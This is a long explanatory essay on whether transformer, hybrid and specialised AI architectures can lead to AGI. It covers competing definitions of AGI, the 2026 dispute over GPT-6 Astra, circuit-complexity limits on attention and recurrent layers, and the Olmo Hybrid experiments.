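# Whether current AI architectures lead to artificial general intelligence: the evidence from hybrid and specialised models

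## The question, the definitions of AGI and the kinds of design involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike AI that can only play chess or only translate French. The best-known AI models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are built in much the same way. A company trains a large neural network, usually a transformer (the dominant design since 2017), to predict text and other data, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Researchers disagree about whether this approach, the present paradigm, can reach AGI.

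Some of the evidence comes from how developers depart from the transformer. They mix new kinds of layer into it, and they connect language models to ordinary programs such as code interpreters and proof checkers. For some tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein, they build a separate network. People who agree on the technical details of these designs still draw opposite conclusions from them about AGI.

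On the progress reading, each new design is a step on a continuous path to AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds a strong form of this view. In Alex Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from April 2026, he said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". On the limits reading, if engineers have to add a new part, the present paradigm was not enough by itself. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, support this reading with a general argument that language models approximate statistical patterns and that people mistake high benchmark scores for the flexibility general intelligence requires. Most of the researchers who answered a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that scaling up current approaches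 would produce AGI. On the efficiency reading, a new design does the same things for less money and is little evidence about AGI either way. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory guides to model architectures, describes the newer layers this way, as a remedy for two of the demands that long texts place on computing resources.

These readings lead to different predictions. If the efficiency reading is right, an older design should catch up once its developers spend more on computation, and the new one's advantage should be in cost, speed and memory rather than in which tasks it can do. If the limits reading is right, the older design should not catch up however much its developers spend, and general-purpose models should keep needing outside help with the same tasks. If the progress reading is right, a new part should add an ability that carries over to tasks its designers did not have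 in mind, and the part should fit into existing models without developers having to start over.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Developers have limited budgets, so a design that does the same work at a hundredth of the cost will do things its predecessor never did for the same money. The limits reading also has a weak form, which is that today's networks work better with tools, as people do. Only the strong form, that no amount of further training would remove the need for tools, counts against the present paradigm.

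### Tokens, attention and recurrence

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which alters them. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model's architecture is the fixed plan of this stack, which specifies the kinds of layer and how they connect. Size, training data and training method are separate from architecture, so two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability.

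Somewhere in the stack information has to travel between tokens, or a pronoun could never take its meaning from a name three pages earlier. In a transformer the attention layers do this. For each token such a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token, at position t, with the key of every token i up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

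output(t) = Σ w(t,i) · v(i), summed over i ≤ t, where w(t,i) is proportional to exp(q(t) · k(i) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A token whose key closely matches the query receives most of the weight, so the layer can fetch a specific name or number from anywhere earlier in the text.

This precision requires a lot of computation and memory. Each attention computation compares queries with keys about half a million times for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million times for a prompt of 10,000, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. While the model writes, each attention layer also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and on a long document it can take up a large share of a chip's memory.

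A recurrent layer avoids both costs. It reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each step. The family includes state-space models such as Mamba, the various forms of linear attention, and Gated DeltaNet, which several Chinese models use. In Gated DeltaNet the memory is a grid of numbers, S, that returns a value when multiplied by a key. For each new token the layer first lets the old contents fade by a factor α. It then works out what value the faded memory returns for the new key, and corrects the memory toward the true value by a fraction β:

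S(t) = α·S(t−1) + β·[v(t) − α·S(t−1)·k(t)]·k(t)ᵀ

The network learns during training how to set α and β for each token. S takes up the same space after ten tokens as after a million. As Raschka points out, it therefore cannot hold every earlier token as a separate entry, and the layer cannot recover information lost in compression.

Many of the same models also use a mixture of experts, which changes a different part of the network. Besides the layers that carry information between tokens, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own and usually hold most of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a mixture of experts, designers split a feed-forward layer into many sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each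 token. This saves computation without changing how tokens exchange information, so a transformer with a mixture of experts is still a transformer.

### Hybrid models, hybrid systems and specialised models

The word "hybrid" covers two quite different things. A hybrid model is one neural network that contains both attention layers and recurrent layers. The recurrent layers do most of the reading cheaply, and every so often an attention layer gives the network exact access to earlier tokens. Raschka finds the ratio between the two more informative than the label, and it varies a good deal:

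| Hybrid model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 20 | 7 |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | 7 in every 8 | 1 in every 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 40 | 8 |

None of these designs drops attention entirely, which fits the idea that exact lookup is worth the extra computation. The published comparisons between the designs are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Ling's developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, but the two models also differ in how many parameters run per token and in other parts of their architecture. Raschka warns that nobody can credit such a gain to the mix of layers without a matched ablation, which compares two models that differ only in that mix.

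A hybrid system combines a neural network with ordinary programs, such as a code interpreter, a search procedure or a proof checker. The network can be a plain transformer. The software that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its tools is called the harness, and it has become a large part of the product. Brockman told Kantrowitz that it was "no longer just about the model. It's about the harness." This is in slight tension with his claim in the same interview that text models will go all the way to AGI. If much of the gain comes from the harness, someone who holds the limits reading can also quote him in support.

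Specialised models are networks whose architecture or training serves one kind of task. Their designers often build in an inductive bias, an assumption that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, as systems that are superhuman in a single domain and therefore not general. The categories overlap, since AlphaGo is also a hybrid system that combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. The distinction still matters because hybrid models provide evidence about layers, hybrid systems about whether networks need other software, and specialised models about what a general-purpose network gives up.

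### Four definitions of AGI

Whether a design is a step toward AGI depends on where AGI lies, and the main definitions put it in different places.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by results, so a language model that calls a calculator, keeps notes in a file and tests its work with other programs would qualify if the whole system did most paid work better than people do, whichever part was responsible. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the definition hides a value judgement. Labour markets, wages and regulation determine what counts as economically valuable, which leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, systems "generally smarter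 than humans". Johnson asked which humans this meant, what the systems would be smarter at, and with what tools.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, instead defines AGI by the ability to learn. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it describes AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system could do every existing job and still fail this standard if it had needed a million examples to learn what a person learns from ten.

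Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, classifies AI systems by generality (narrow or general) and performance, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. "Emerging" performance is about as good as an unskilled person's or somewhat better, "Competent" is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" is better than everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that AlphaGo rates as Virtuoso among narrow systems, while the chatbots of about 2024 reached only Emerging among general ones. They also object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it. When researchers say "AGI" without further comment, they often mean the Competent level of general performance, as *From AGI to ASI* does.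 The framework measures what a system can do and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), gives little weight to the process behind it.

Of the four definitions, the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest in its coverage. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of psychological testing, to divide cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, and adapts human test batteries to machines. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from new experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions,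 points out that the proposal does not state whether performance that a user has to prompt is enough, and does not score acting on one's own initiative.

That zero for memory shows why the choice of definition matters for architecture. Under Hendrycks's scheme, a design that let a network store new experience would remove one of the largest remaining deficits. Under OpenAI's charter, a text file of notes would be enough, provided the system could do the work. Brockman takes the second view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called it a detail whether memory sits in the network's weights or in a scratchpad, and even whether the system is a transformer. He added that models with scratchpads had gone much further than seemed reasonable two years earlier, when people in the field thought very long contexts were the answer. Someone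 who shares his view will tend to be interested in a model's layers only for their effect on cost, while someone who wants human-like learning will have other reasons to care about them.

### The dispute of September 2026

A public dispute soon showed how much depends on the choice of definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had under an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification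 on X that "AGI has arrived".

Huang had made the same claim in March, Fortune (2026) reported, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of a billion dollars. Huang replied that AGI in this sense was already here, and noted that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Few researchers accept that test. In September Huang offered no test, while Brockman at least relied on the "generally smarter than humans" wording, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same article lists Nvidia's interests: it sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Gary Marcus publicly asked about Huang's financial incentive, as Fortune (2026) noted that week. His question is fair, but answering it would not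 settle whether Huang's claim is true.

The most systematic reply came from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first observes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra's results with many proposals, including Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (a machine enters a stranger's home and makes coffee) and the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage chose, of which a system should complete at least eight.

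The results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. For some of the classic proposals, including the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of related models. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. If several systems can do something together, that does not necessarily mean any one of them can do it alone, and the same applies to hybrid systems.

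Other critics disputed the inference from benchmark scores to AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". In his view, ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark that Brockman had celebrated, covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but not the rest of human intelligence. The ARC Prize foundation agreed in substance. It declined to call Astra AGI even though the model scored 99.9% in one harness, and 62.7% in another. Johnson argued that the public evidence could not support the claim that Astra is AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument also undermines any flat claim that Astra is not AGI.

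On some definitions, the answer was yes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that Astra met the definition the consultancy had published thirteen months earlier. Whether Astra met the definition in OpenAI's own charter remained open. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of tasks from paid occupations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

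The declarations are therefore almost no help in answering the question of architecture. It is more useful to ask which ability a design adds and whether the older design could have acquired it too.

### A parts list for AGI

Roman Leventov gave an early and unusually concrete version of the progress reading in a 2023 forum post, shortly after Mamba appeared. He argued that the field had previously had only one kind of network block that worked very well, and now had two with opposite strengths. The transformer block was better for working with the material at hand, and Mamba's was better for long-term memorisation. He thought this trade-off was fundamental, so no single block could be best at both and mixtures would beat pure designs. He also cited the writer Anatoly Levenchuk's argument that conventional algorithms are several orders of magnitude more efficient than neural networks for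 some work, such as physical simulation, planning and checking proofs, so it makes sense to plug them in.

Leventov concluded from this that about five core types of network block would suffice for AGI, among them the transformer, the Mamba-style block and probably some kind of graph neural network (one that operates on nodes and the links between them). A few dozen classical algorithms, such as search and dynamic programming, would direct the networks, and the system would also need a dozen or two tools, such as a physics simulator, an algebra engine and a theorem prover. He used OpenAI's charter definition of AGI and said that surpassing all biological intelligence, down to the folding of proteins, would take a far greater variety of parts. An AGI built from the shorter list would not be optimal, but he guessed that it would come within a factor of ten of the best possible computing efficiency.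 He thought this was close enough for the money and expertise already invested in the existing blocks to keep them in use, so the transformer would survive up to the first AGI and beyond.

Leventov offered the numbers in this list as conjectures. He had better evidence for mixing, though it supported his case less clearly than he suggested. He cited experiments with StripedHyena, in which a network of three quarters Hyena layers (a substitute for attention that needs less computation) and one quarter attention trained twice as efficiently as a pure transformer, which trained twice as efficiently as pure Hyena. This saving in computation fits the efficiency reading at least as well as the progress reading. A commenter on the post also pointed out that adding attention to Mamba had brought no significant gain in the Mamba developers' own tests.

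Leventov was arguing against a view he considered widespread among people who work on AI safety, that someone will invent a new block that beats all the existing ones and a complete overhaul will follow. Some of them expect this to happen once AI systems begin to improve AI. The disagreement matters in practice because methods for inspecting or controlling transformers will stay useful only if transformers remain in use. One commenter leaned toward the overhaul, suspecting that AGI will work better once it draws more on neuroscience, and that it may then be so different that findings about today's architectures are hard to apply to it. Another thought the two views were compatible, since automated search could find new blocks and add them to the existing ones without replacing them. In that case, the two sides may find it hard to agree afterwards on who was right.

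Outsiders can hardly check Leventov's forecast for the strongest models, because the leading companies mostly keep their architectures secret. When Stratechery asked about the size and architecture of Astra, Brockman declined to discuss internal details, except to say that the training run had used more than 100,000 graphics processors, so Astra could be a plain transformer, a hybrid model or something else. Evidence about layers comes mostly from open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron, which anyone can download and inspect. The closed laboratories may have tried the same layers, and kept or dropped them, without telling anyone.

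## What attention and recurrent layers can and cannot compute

A theorem about a type of layer applies to every model that uses it, including models whose designs companies keep secret. The strongest formal argument for the limits reading rests on such a theorem. It concerns a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer in one forward pass, or one run through those layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no amount of training will let this network track a situation through an unlimited number of changes. Following a chess game or a running computer program requires this kind of tracking, so the limit looks serious for AGI.

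### Five cups and two classes of circuit

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then those at 3 and 5, then those at 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to position 5, and stays there. If the same swaps are made in reverse order, the ball ends at position 2. The ball's final position therefore depends on the order of the swaps, not just on how often each pair is swapped. A simple program can track the cups through any number of swaps by storing which of the 120 possible arrangements they are in and updating it after each swap.

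The general task is state tracking, which means working out the final state of a system from its initial state and a sequence of actions. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the cups as a standard hard case. A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, which makes training fast, but it has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. The weighted averages in an attention layer cannot fully reflect the order of a long series of updates. A network could apply one swap per layer, but then it would need as many layers as there are swaps.

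A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the cups, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. No one knows whether another method could handle a game of any length in a fixed number of rounds.

Complexity theorists ask this about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in levels. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The pairing method shows that the cup problem is in NC1. In the class TC0, the number of levels stays constant as the input grows. Gates can have any number of inputs, and circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs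 are 1. The number of gates can grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input's length.

A transformer layer does little more than add and multiply numbers, which majority gates can do in a few levels. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this in 2023 to prove that a transformer of fixed depth, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC0. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody has proved that NC1 contains anything more. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing swaps of five objects, as in the cup game, is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the five-cup game were in TC0, as the four-cup game is known to be, the two classes would be equal. Most theorists think the classes differ. If they do, no fixed-depth transformer answering in one pass can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

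The words "arbitrarily many" limit the theorem's practical importance. Large models have several dozen layers. If one or two layers could carry out a round of the pairing method, such a model could follow the cups through more swaps than any prompt will ever contain, and the theorem would still hold. The small models that Merrill and colleagues trained are better evidence of whether training finds this method. On a version of the game written as computer code, the transformer's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of updates rose, while a purely recurrent model and a hybrid model stayed near perfect. These were toy models, so the result is weak evidence of what a much larger transformer might learn.

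### The conjecture in December 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so arguments that rest on unproved conjectures need checking. Aaronson (2026) recounts two of these results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the widely believed Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Both companies then proved VP ≠ VNP, the also widely believed conjecture that the permanent, a function of a matrix, has no small circuits made of addition and multiplication gates. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field, fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation and rose to 96% after the proof.

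Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about the running time of a much harder problem. The proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, and the theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Fortnow's catalogue of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about TC0 and NC1.

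The conjecture therefore appears to be neither proved nor refuted. That could change quickly, because theorists have known since 2019 that a seemingly modest improvement to one existing kind of circuit bound would separate the two classes. A proof would make the limit on transformers unconditional, while a refutation would probably remove it, since a transformer with enough blank tokens in its input to use as working space can solve every problem in TC0.

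### What a fixed memory cannot hold

Recurrent layers read the swaps in order, which suits them to the cups, but their memory has a fixed size. Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid model that Merrill and colleagues trained against a matching transformer, uses Gated DeltaNet for its recurrent layers. Each of these has 30 heads, which are copies of the mechanism working side by side, and each head's memory is a grid of 96 by 192 numbers at 16 bits apiece:

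30 × 96 × 192 × 16 = 8,847,360 bits, or about 1.05 mebibytes

A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. One layer can therefore store at most about 530,000 random tokens, even with an optimal encoding. Beyond that length there are more possible texts than memory states, so at least two different texts must produce the same state, and no later layer that reads only this memory can distinguish them. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that adding recurrent layers raises this limit only by the sum of their memories.

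The usable capacity is much lower than this. Gated DeltaNet looks values up by key, and keys of length 96 have only 96 independent directions. Each head can therefore hold 96 arbitrary values before they begin to interfere with one another, for a total of 2,880 across the layer. An attention layer has no such limit because its cache grows with the text. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, the cache of one standard attention layer takes up 512 mebibytes for 32,000 tokens, 485 times as much as the recurrent layer. A common form of attention that uses less memory needs 128 mebibytes.

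Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens, and a model rarely needs to recall all of it, so a fixed-size memory can handle more real text than random text. It is less adequate for serial numbers, variable names and exact quotations. Merrill and colleagues cite work by Simran Arora and others that attributes most of the gap in prediction quality between recurrent models and transformers to this kind of recall.

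In their own small recall test, the model read a list of bits and had to give the one at a stated position. The purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would score 50%, while the transformer stayed near perfect. Even one small head can hold more than 128 bits, so the memory was almost certainly not full. The model had probably not learned a good way to store and retrieve the bits. As with the transformer and the cups, errors appeared well before the provable limit.

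### Which recurrent layers can follow the cups

Not every recurrent layer can track state. Plain linear attention adds a contribution from each token to its memory, and a sum is the same in any order. Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by a fading factor before adding the new contribution, but it never moves the numbers to different positions. Merrill and others proved in 2024 that Mamba's computations also stay within TC0. This complicates Leventov's picture of the transformer and Mamba as blocks with opposite strengths, because they have the same weakness in tracking the cups.

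Gated DeltaNet can do better, though only after a small change. Multiplying out its update rule gives

S(t) = α·S(t−1)·(I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory as it was. The bracket determines what happens to the old contents. Take two entries of the memory, let the key k be (1, −1)/√2, and set β to 1. The bracket then replaces both entries with their average, and the layer can no longer tell which was which. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed using 2β in the bracket instead of β. With the same key, the bracket now exchanges the two entries, which is exactly a swap of two cups. To play the full game, the layer needs five entries and, for each swap, a key that picks out the right pair. The fading factor α also has to stay close to 1, or the arrangement gradually disappears.

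A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. In the example, the change takes one eigenvalue from 0 to −1, hence the name "negative eigenvalues". The small models needed this change. Without it, the recurrent model gave the right answer 22% of the time after 128 updates and the hybrid model 36%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options.

Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues. The theorem's proof depends on negative eigenvalues, so the theorem is not evidence that these hybrid models have a new ability. They do need less memory, and their developers presumably wanted to lower costs.

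### What a mixture adds

The Olmo Hybrid paper's main theorem concerns a task that needs both recall and state tracking. The model reads a program that begins with a long list of bits, sets five variables, a to e, to positions in the list, and then swaps the variables' values over many lines. The model must then predict the bit at the position stored in a. A recurrent model fails once the list is too long for its memory, and a transformer of fixed depth fails once there are enough swaps. Only the transformer result depends on a conjecture, that TC0 and NC1 differ.

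A hybrid model can solve the task by switching layer types once. Its recurrent layers can first work out the final value of a, and an attention layer can then fetch the bit at that position. The opposite order also works, with attention fetching all five bits at the start and the recurrent layers then swapping the bits instead of the positions. In the experiments, the hybrid model with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect up to 128 exchanges, while the transformer and the recurrent model both got worse. The hybrid model without negative eigenvalues fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Checks in the training examples gave all the models some help by revealing the variables' values partway through the program.

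Merrill and colleagues also prove a broader result, that a hybrid model can solve every problem in NC1 if it receives enough blank tokens as working space. These problems include working out whether a deeply nested logical formula is true. A transformer with the same blank tokens can solve only problems in TC0. The proof for hybrid models uses Barrington's theorem. The attention layers translate the problem into a series of rearrangements of five objects, and the recurrent layers carry them out.

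Cooper and colleagues prove that hybrid models can do some tasks with less memory than purely recurrent models or transformers. In one task, selective copying, the model has to find the most recent number in a long text and copy the token that many places back. A purely recurrent model needs a memory that grows with the length of the passage it may have to copy from. A transformer needs attention windows that together reach back to the number, which full attention provides, but only with a large cache. They construct a small hybrid model whose working memory grows more slowly than the text. In their experiments, trained hybrid models did as well as pure models with up to six times as many parameters on some tasks, and were about 10% more accurate than transformers on sequences longer than those in training. A sixfold saving is substantial, but a larger budget could make up the difference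 on those tasks.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what recurrent layers can add to attention. The task is a chain of L lookups in which each result determines where to look next. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can complete the chain in one pass, but a hybrid model with L − 1 attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each of them. For a chain of two lookups, three attention layers are enough, whereas one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers fails. The proof covers Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and any other layer with a small fixed memory, and it does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

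Its weakness is that it applies only to extremely long prompts. For a chain of two, the prompt must have at least (H·d·p)^1024 tokens, where H is the number of heads, d the size of each head and p the number of bits per number. With 32 heads of size 128 at 16 bits, the minimum is 2^16,384 tokens, a number almost five thousand digits long. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the task is theoretical and that its practical implications need testing. They also conclude that adding linear attention "does not yield substantial performance gains", which is too broad. This may hold for chains of lookups, but the theorem about the five variables describes a task where the right recurrent layers do help. The two results are compatible because recurrent layers can extend what attention does without being able to replace it.

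### From the theorems to AGI

All these limits apply to a single pass, and a language model makes one pass for every token it writes. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought, each pass can read the results of all the earlier ones. A transformer can write down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, so each step only requires applying one swap to a list of five labels. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that chain of thought lets a transformer of constant size simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. Such algorithms can solve every problem in NC1 and, theorists believe, many others. Ye and colleagues describe both this result and one by Lijie Chen and others, who proved that a small one-layer transformer that writes out its steps can complete the chain of L lookups that a small L-layer transformer cannot complete without them.

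Writing out intermediate steps helps recurrent models less than transformers, because recurrent models must recall those steps from a fixed-size memory. According to work by Kaiyue Wen and others, cited by Ye and colleagues, a recurrent model with chain of thought is still exponentially weaker than a transformer with chain of thought on algorithmic problems, under mild assumptions. Adding attention layers or a retrieval tool can narrow the gap. For a model that writes as it works, exact recall may be more useful than the ability to track state internally, because writing makes up for the transformer's difficulty with state tracking, which had seemed its most damaging weakness.

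The repair is slow. For 1,000 swaps, writing five labels after each takes at least 5,000 tokens, whereas a suitable hybrid model could in principle answer at once. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write a loop of a few lines, and the interpreter follows a million swaps without error. A defender of the limits reading can fairly object that the interpreter then did the tracking. This does not matter under OpenAI's charter. It would matter to someone who thinks general intelligence has to be in the network itself, but they would also need to explain why people who use pencil and paper count as generally intelligent.

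The argument from a single pass is also too broad, because it would rule out AGI from nearly every architecture that anyone could afford to train, including those proposed as the transformer's successors. Training on huge amounts of text is practical only if a network can process long sequences in parallel. Merrill and colleagues point out that no such network can solve every polynomial-time problem in one pass, unless another standard conjecture is false. This limit applies to hybrid models too.

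The theorem about chain of thought guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and mistakes can accumulate over a long chain. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right, and never checks them, will finish 1,000 swaps without an error only about 37% of the time. The same caution applies to hybrid models. Merrill and colleagues defend an "expressivity thesis", which holds that researchers should make an architecture able to represent as many problems as possible while keeping it trainable, and rely on training to find the right solution. This is a reasonable research strategy, but their proofs do not show that training will find that solution.

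Only a weak version of the argument from these limits holds up. Today's transformers need to write out intermediate steps or use a tool for long sequential work, and they are at a disadvantage when it is unclear in advance which changes will matter. For instance, a model reading a large code base is unlikely to write down every variable's value at every line, so it may have to go back and reconstruct a value later. A suitable recurrent layer could carry some of that information forward. This is a good reason to build hybrid models with negative eigenvalues, but it is weak evidence that the present paradigm cannot reach AGI, because that paradigm already includes written reasoning.

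## Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid model trained against a matching transformer

The theorems about layers don't establish whether a hybrid model is better at ordinary language. Testing this is expensive because it requires training two large models that differ in their layers and as little as possible in other ways. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code along with its models, came close to doing this in March 2026. It already had Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and it trained a hybrid counterpart on up to 6 trillion tokens.

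### The change of layers

Three quarters of Olmo 3 7B's layers use sliding-window attention, which limits each token to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The remaining layers use full attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces all the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, giving a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. The experiment therefore compares two efficient substitutes for full attention.

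Merrill and colleagues write the update rule of their Gated DeltaNet layers, which includes the change that allows negative eigenvalues, as

S(t) = S(t−1)·α·(I − 2β·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ

y(t) = S(t)·q(t)

The symbols are the same as before, with q for the token's query and y for the layer's output. Unlike the standard rule, this one does not multiply the new value by β. The key has length 1, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the memory is the single row (5, 3), so that it holds 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). A token arrives with key (1, 0) and value 4, and α is close enough to 1 to ignore. The new memory is (5·(1 − 2β) + 4, 3). If β is near 0, the layer adds the new value to the old one and stores about 9. If β is ½, 4 replaces the old value. If β is near 1, the old value changes sign before the addition, which leaves about −1. The 3 stays the same in every case, and a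 query of (0, 1) retrieves it. Since the network sets β for each token, it can learn when to add to, replace or reverse what it has stored.

A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than the layer it replaces, so the developers removed two of the 32 heads. This left the hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters, compared with Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. The hybrid trained slightly faster, so needing fewer tokens than Olmo 3 also means needing less computation.

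The match is good but falls short of the ablation that Raschka asks for, because Olmo Hybrid also differed from the transformer in its training data and learning-rate schedule. It used an improved data mix that Ai2 had prepared for the larger Olmo 3 32B. A preliminary run with the older data showed similar trends early in training. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an article by one of the developers, slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the two models "almost identical" apart from their architecture.

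### Results at 7 billion parameters

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same loss on web pages with 35% fewer. Loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. On six other benchmarks, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 with 19% to 58% fewer training tokens.

The final scores are less one-sided. In the table, "pretrained" models have completed only the main training run. The "final base" models have also had mid-training (a shorter stage on more carefully selected data) and training on long documents. The last four rows are tests that Ai2 held out while developing Olmo 3.

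| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, final base | Hybrid, final base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
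| BBH (varied reasoning) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
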